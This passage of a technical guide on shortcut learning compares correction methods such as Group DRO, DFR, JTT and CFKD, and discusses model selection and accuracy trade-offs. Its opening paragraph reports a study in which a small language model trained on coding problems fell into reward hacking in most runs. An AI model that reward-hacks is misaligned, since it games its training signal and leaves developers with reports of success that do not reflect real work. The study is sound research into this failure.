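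Developers can also change the difficulty of the problems in the mixture. Wong and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on equally large sets of coding problems that differed in difficulty. All ten runs ended in reward hacking on the hardest set, where the model initially solved about 20% of the problems, compared with six of ten on the easiest, where it initially solved 49%. With so few runs, that difference could be due to chance (Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.09), but hacking also began significantly later on the easier problems, by about 70 steps on average. A model that can solve more of its problems without hacking earns more reward for doing so, which resembles the benefit of keeping graphs within a transformer's capacity.

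## Choosing a method and selecting the final model

The choice of method depends mainly on which examples have group labels and whether the data contains any conflicting examples. These two factors also limit how reliably one can pick the best of several trained networks, and a poor pick can cancel the benefit of a good method.

### Matching the method to the available data

| What is available | What to try first |
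|---|---|
| Group labels on the training data | Subsampling or resampling by group, then Group DRO |
| Group labels on the validation data only | Retraining the last layer on a group-balanced part of that data |
| No group labels | Retraining the last layer with balanced classes |
| A program that can generate or edit examples | New examples in which the cue is independent of the label |
| No conflicting examples | Collecting or making some |

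When the training data has group labels, simple balancing is a sensible first method to try, because Group DRO clearly beat it only on MultiNLI in the broad comparison by Youbi Idrissi and colleagues.

Group labels on the validation data can be used either to retrain the last layer (DFR) or to tune a method such as JTT. Retraining did better in published results collected by Garg and colleagues. On CelebA, DFR reached 86.9% worst-group and 91.1% average accuracy, compared with 81.1% and 88.0% for JTT. DFR also did better on Waterbirds, but there it has the advantage of extra conflicting images.

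The best evidence on working without any group labels comes from *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which compared 20 methods on 12 datasets by training over 10,000 networks. In its hardest setting, neither the training nor the validation data had group labels, so methods such as Group DRO treated each class as a group. The table shows worst-group test accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Average of all 12 |
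|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 69.1% | 57.6% | 63.2% | 66.4% | 59.9% |
| LfF | 75.0% | 53.0% | 42.2% | 57.3% | 52.9% |
| JTT | 71.2% | 48.3% | 51.0% | 65.1% | 60.1% |
| Group DRO by class | 73.1% | 68.3% | 61.5% | 64.1% | 64.5% |
| Last layer retrained with balanced classes (CRT) | 76.3% | 69.6% | 67.8% | 65.4% | 66.1% |
| DFR by class | 89.0% | 73.7% | 64.4% | 63.8% | 66.2% |

The two methods that retrain the last layer did best on average, while JTT barely improved on standard training. DFR's 89.0% on Waterbirds is probably misleading, because DFR usually retrains on a balanced validation set, and balancing it requires knowing the shortcut.

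If a program can edit the suspected cue, it can supply conflicting examples. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, tested a method that proposes edits based on the network's mistakes. When the method chose from exact edits suited to each benchmark, it beat methods that use group labels on Waterbirds and UrbanCars. When AI models produced the edits, it did worse than with exact edits but still beat standard training on five of six benchmarks.

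Balancing needs training examples in which the shortcut and the intended feature predict different labels. Yang and colleagues found that balancing lowered worst-group accuracy by 0.4 points on average on datasets whose test images had attributes missing from the training data. If the training data has no conflicting examples, a person has to specify the intended feature and then collect or make some.

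### A comparison with very few conflicting examples

Delzer and Bender compared five correction methods on much smaller datasets than the usual benchmarks. Besides DFR and Group DRO, they tested three methods based on explanations of the network's behaviour:

- P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's internal representation that corresponds to the cue and removes it.
- RR-ClArC finds the same direction and penalises the network for being sensitive to it.
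- Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) edits each image until the network changes its answer, then asks a teacher whether the true class has changed. If it hasn't, CFKD adds the edited image to the training data with its original label.

The nine datasets covered five tasks, including recognising smiles with a watermark as the cue, hair colour with gender as the cue, and cancer in tissue images with a hospital's colour tint as the cue. Four of the tasks had two versions each. In these eight datasets, the cue matched the label for 98% of the images in one or both classes. Each had 800 training and 200 validation images, so a group whose cue conflicted with its label had only 8 training and 2 validation images. The fifth task, judging the maturity of ovarian follicles, kept its natural proportions.

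Delzer and Bender ran the four methods that need group labels once with the true labels and once with labels from SpRAy, the heatmap clustering method described earlier. SpRAy gave usable labels for only five of the nine datasets. The table averages their published test results. Average group accuracy is the mean of the four groups' accuracies.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy, nine datasets, true labels | Average group accuracy, nine datasets, true labels | Average group accuracy, five datasets, true labels | Average group accuracy, five datasets, SpRAy labels |
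|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 22.3% | 64.7% | 63.7% | 63.7% |
| DFR | 35.8% | 68.8% | 69.6% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO | 48.4% | 71.3% | 71.0% | 70.2% |
| P-ClArC | 47.9% | 75.2% | 77.6% | 74.3% |
| RR-ClArC | 60.5% | 78.9% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| CFKD (uses no group labels) | 63.4% | 84.1% | 85.0% | 85.0% |

CFKD had the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine datasets, but the comparison favoured it. Its teacher, which stood in for a human expert, was a network trained on a version of the data with equal groups. The other methods had no such source of information. CFKD also failed to improve results on one of the two tissue datasets, and Delzer and Bender couldn't explain why. CFKD is the only one of the five methods that can work when the conflicting groups contain no examples.

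DFR was at a particular disadvantage because Delzer and Bender, to give every method the same data, retrained the last layer on images the network had already seen. On most datasets they used 32 images, and the network usually classified all of them correctly before retraining, so there was almost no loss to reduce. DFR did much better on the follicles, where it had 93 images per group and the network initially classified only 81.6% of them correctly. These results are therefore a reason to keep some conflicting examples out of the main training run, and weak evidence against DFR when held-out examples are available.

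SpRAy worked well only for the simplest cue, the brightness of a plain background. In one watermark dataset, it assigned 30 images to a group that had 10, and only 20% of them belonged there. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so Delzer and Bender had to draw most of the clusters by hand. Drawing them would be harder for someone who doesn't already know the cue.

### How many validation examples selection needs

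With two validation images in a group, the measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A network that is right half the time on that group has a 25% chance of getting both images right. If 20 settings all produce such a network, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one scores 100% is 99.7%. We can't use the score to tell that network from one that has learned the intended feature.

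For a true accuracy p and n examples, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

| Validation examples in the group | Standard error at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2 | 28 points |
| 8 | 14 points |
| 50 | 5.7 points |
| 200 | 2.8 points |
| 800 | 1.4 points |

Even 50 examples can separate only large differences. A measured 80% is compatible with true accuracies from roughly 69% to 91%.

Delzer and Bender chose settings by average group accuracy on the validation data, where one image from a group of two changes the score by 12.5 points. This made selection unreliable, most clearly for RR-ClArC, which has many settings to tune. On a watermark dataset with SpRAy labels, the 20 settings with the best validation scores differed widely in test accuracy. The setting ranked twelfth on validation would have done about as well on the test set as the best network trained with true labels,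 but the one they selected reached only 57.0%. Group DRO gave steadier results, probably because they tuned only its weight decay.

When conflicting examples are this scarce, comparing a few settings is safer than searching hundreds. Labelling more validation data also helps, and class labels can reduce the work by limiting the search to one class. At the proportions of the Waterbirds training set, finding 50 waterbirds on land means looking through about 1,000 images if the search is limited to waterbirds, or about 4,300 if it covers all birds.

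### Selecting a model without group labels

Many methods described as working without group labels still use them for tuning, as Liu and colleagues did with JTT. In ProME, which ranks checkpoints after retraining their last layers, Wang and colleagues train only the features without group labels. They use group-labelled validation data to fit the last layer, tune its regularisation and choose the final network.

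Results can be much worse when these labels are missing. JTT's worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 81.1% in the original paper and 48.3% in the comparison by Yang and colleagues, where standard training reached 57.6%. The missing labels probably don't explain the whole difference, since the two studies also tuned JTT differently. In Yang and colleagues' own experiments, doing without validation group labels lowered results by less than 2 points on average, as long as they selected models by worst-class accuracy, the accuracy on the class where the network does worst.

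In tests on six datasets, stopping training at the highest worst-class accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy that was, on average, 1.8 points below that of the best possible stopping point. The gap was 15.0 points when training stopped at the highest overall accuracy.

Worst-class accuracy works well when the worst group belongs to a class that the network often gets wrong, such as blond people in CelebA. It can fail when the shortcut affects the classes equally. Suppose a validation set has the same proportions as the Waterbirds training set. A network that uses only the background gets 95% of each class right, while one that uses the bird and is right 93% of the time in every group gets 93% of each class right. Worst-class accuracy would select the first network, whose worst-group accuracy is zero. The results for MetaShift, the only one of the six datasets with a shortcut but no class imbalance,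 are consistent with this. Selecting by worst-class accuracy did only 0.4 points better there than selecting by overall accuracy.

Garg and colleagues instead infer the groups from the network itself. Their classifier divides each class into an easy and a hard branch, according to whether the examples were classified correctly at an earlier stage of training. They then measure validation accuracy on each branch and use the lowest value as an estimate of worst-group accuracy. Because accuracy estimates from small branches are noisy, they keep adding branches unless this value falls more than 1.96 standard errors below the best so far. At 90% accuracy with 50 examples, that margin is 8.3 percentage points. They report that the estimate closely followed true worst-group accuracy on their benchmarks, but it depends on the hard branches containing the examples that conflict with the shortcut.

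### When removing one shortcut strengthens another

In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), Li and colleagues showed that reducing a network's reliance on one shortcut can increase its reliance on another. Alavi explains how this can happen with a linear model. Suppose that a feature matches the label in a fraction ρ of the training data. Its strength is then

$$s=\ln\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

If the features are independent within each class, the model's score for a group of examples equals the strength of the intended feature, plus the strengths of the shortcuts that agree with the label, minus the strengths of the shortcuts that conflict with it. The model classifies the group correctly when this score is positive.

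Take city and country cars, and suppose that the car itself has a strength of 2, the background 3 and an object beside the car 2.5. These correspond to features that match the label 88%, 95% and 92% of the time. Editing every training image to have a random background removes the background's contribution:

| Examples | Score before | Score after randomising the background |
|---|---|---|
| Both cues agree with the label | 7.5 | 4.5 |
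| Only the background conflicts | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Only the object conflicts | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Both conflict | −3.5 | −0.5 |

The model now misclassifies images in which only the object conflicts, because the background no longer makes up for the misleading object. Worst-group accuracy still rose, and Alavi proves that in this model, randomising more shortcuts never lowers it. Some shortcuts can remain, as long as the intended feature is stronger than all of them combined.

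Deep networks trained on images showed the same pattern in Alavi's experiments. But the proof covers only edits that change one cue and leave everything else alone. Its guarantee doesn't extend to JTT, because JTT's upweighting can strengthen a second shortcut, as it did on UrbanCars.

With two known shortcuts, one can balance the groups defined by the label and both cues, but these groups quickly become small. If each cue conflicts with the label in 5% of 8,000 images, independently of the other, only about 20 images conflict with both. Generating new examples is then more practical than reweighting the existing ones.

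### Errors in edited examples

An edit can change the intended feature by accident while the example keeps its old label. Alavi calculates how many such errors the linear model tolerates. If the intended feature matches the label in a fraction p of the original data, and one remaining shortcut matches it in a fraction ρ, the share of faulty edits must stay below

$$\delta^*=\frac{p-\rho}{2p-1}$$

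For p = 0.95, the limit is 16.7% when ρ is 0.80 but 1.1% when ρ is 0.94. When no shortcut remains, ρ is 0.5 and the limit is 50%.

The limit can disappear when the model fits all its training data perfectly. In a simulation without noise, one faulty edit among 1,000 examples reduced worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps, because the model could fit that example only by relying on the remaining shortcut. An ℓ2 penalty restored some tolerance for faulty edits.

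A person should therefore check a random sample of the edits. If they find no errors in 50 edits, the true error rate could still be as high as 5.8% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), which may be too high when a strong shortcut remains.

### The cost in average accuracy

Shortcuts are often predictive in the training data, so removing them can reduce average accuracy. How much it falls depends on the method. In the Waterbirds results that Garg and colleagues collected, average accuracy was 92.7% for Group DRO and 96.7% for DFR, although their worst-group accuracies differed by only 1.4 points.

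Whether the loss of accuracy is acceptable depends on how common conflicting examples will be in use. Suppose a standard network is right on 99% of aligned examples and 70% of conflicting ones, and a corrected network is right on 94% of both. The corrected network has the higher average accuracy once more than 17% of examples are conflicting. Below that share, it is still the better choice if errors on conflicting examples are especially harmful.

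Worst-group accuracy can also rise while false alarms increase. Yang and colleagues found that networks with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. Precision is the share of examples assigned to a class that belong to it. Suppose 50 of 1,000 X-rays show a disease. One network finds 30 of the 50 and wrongly flags 19 healthy patients. Another finds 45 but wrongly flags 95. If the sick and the healthy are the two groups, the second network has higher worst-group accuracy (90% versus 60%) but lower precision for the disease (32% versus 61%). For medical uses, it makes sense to set a minimum precision before comparing networks.

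### Signs of failure and what to try next

| Sign | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting examples are nearly all correct in training but often wrong in validation | The network has memorised them | Stop earlier, increase weight decay, subsample or add new conflicting examples |
| The loss is close to zero before last-layer retraining starts | The network has already fitted the retraining data | Retrain on held-out examples |
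| Validation accuracy rises but test accuracy does not | The selected setting did well by chance | Compare fewer settings and label more validation examples |
| One group improves and another gets worse | There is a second shortcut | Test the cues separately and together, then balance or edit both |
| Upweighting lowers accuracy in every group | Many upweighted examples are mislabelled or too difficult | Inspect a sample, then correct labels or lower the weights |
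| Worst-group accuracy improves, but editing the cue still changes many predictions | The network still uses the shortcut | Add examples that contradict the remaining rule |

If last-layer retraining fails despite plenty of balanced held-out data, the next step is to train the whole network on balanced data. If that fails too, training the same architecture on a small set without the shortcut can help show whether it is able to learn the feature at all.
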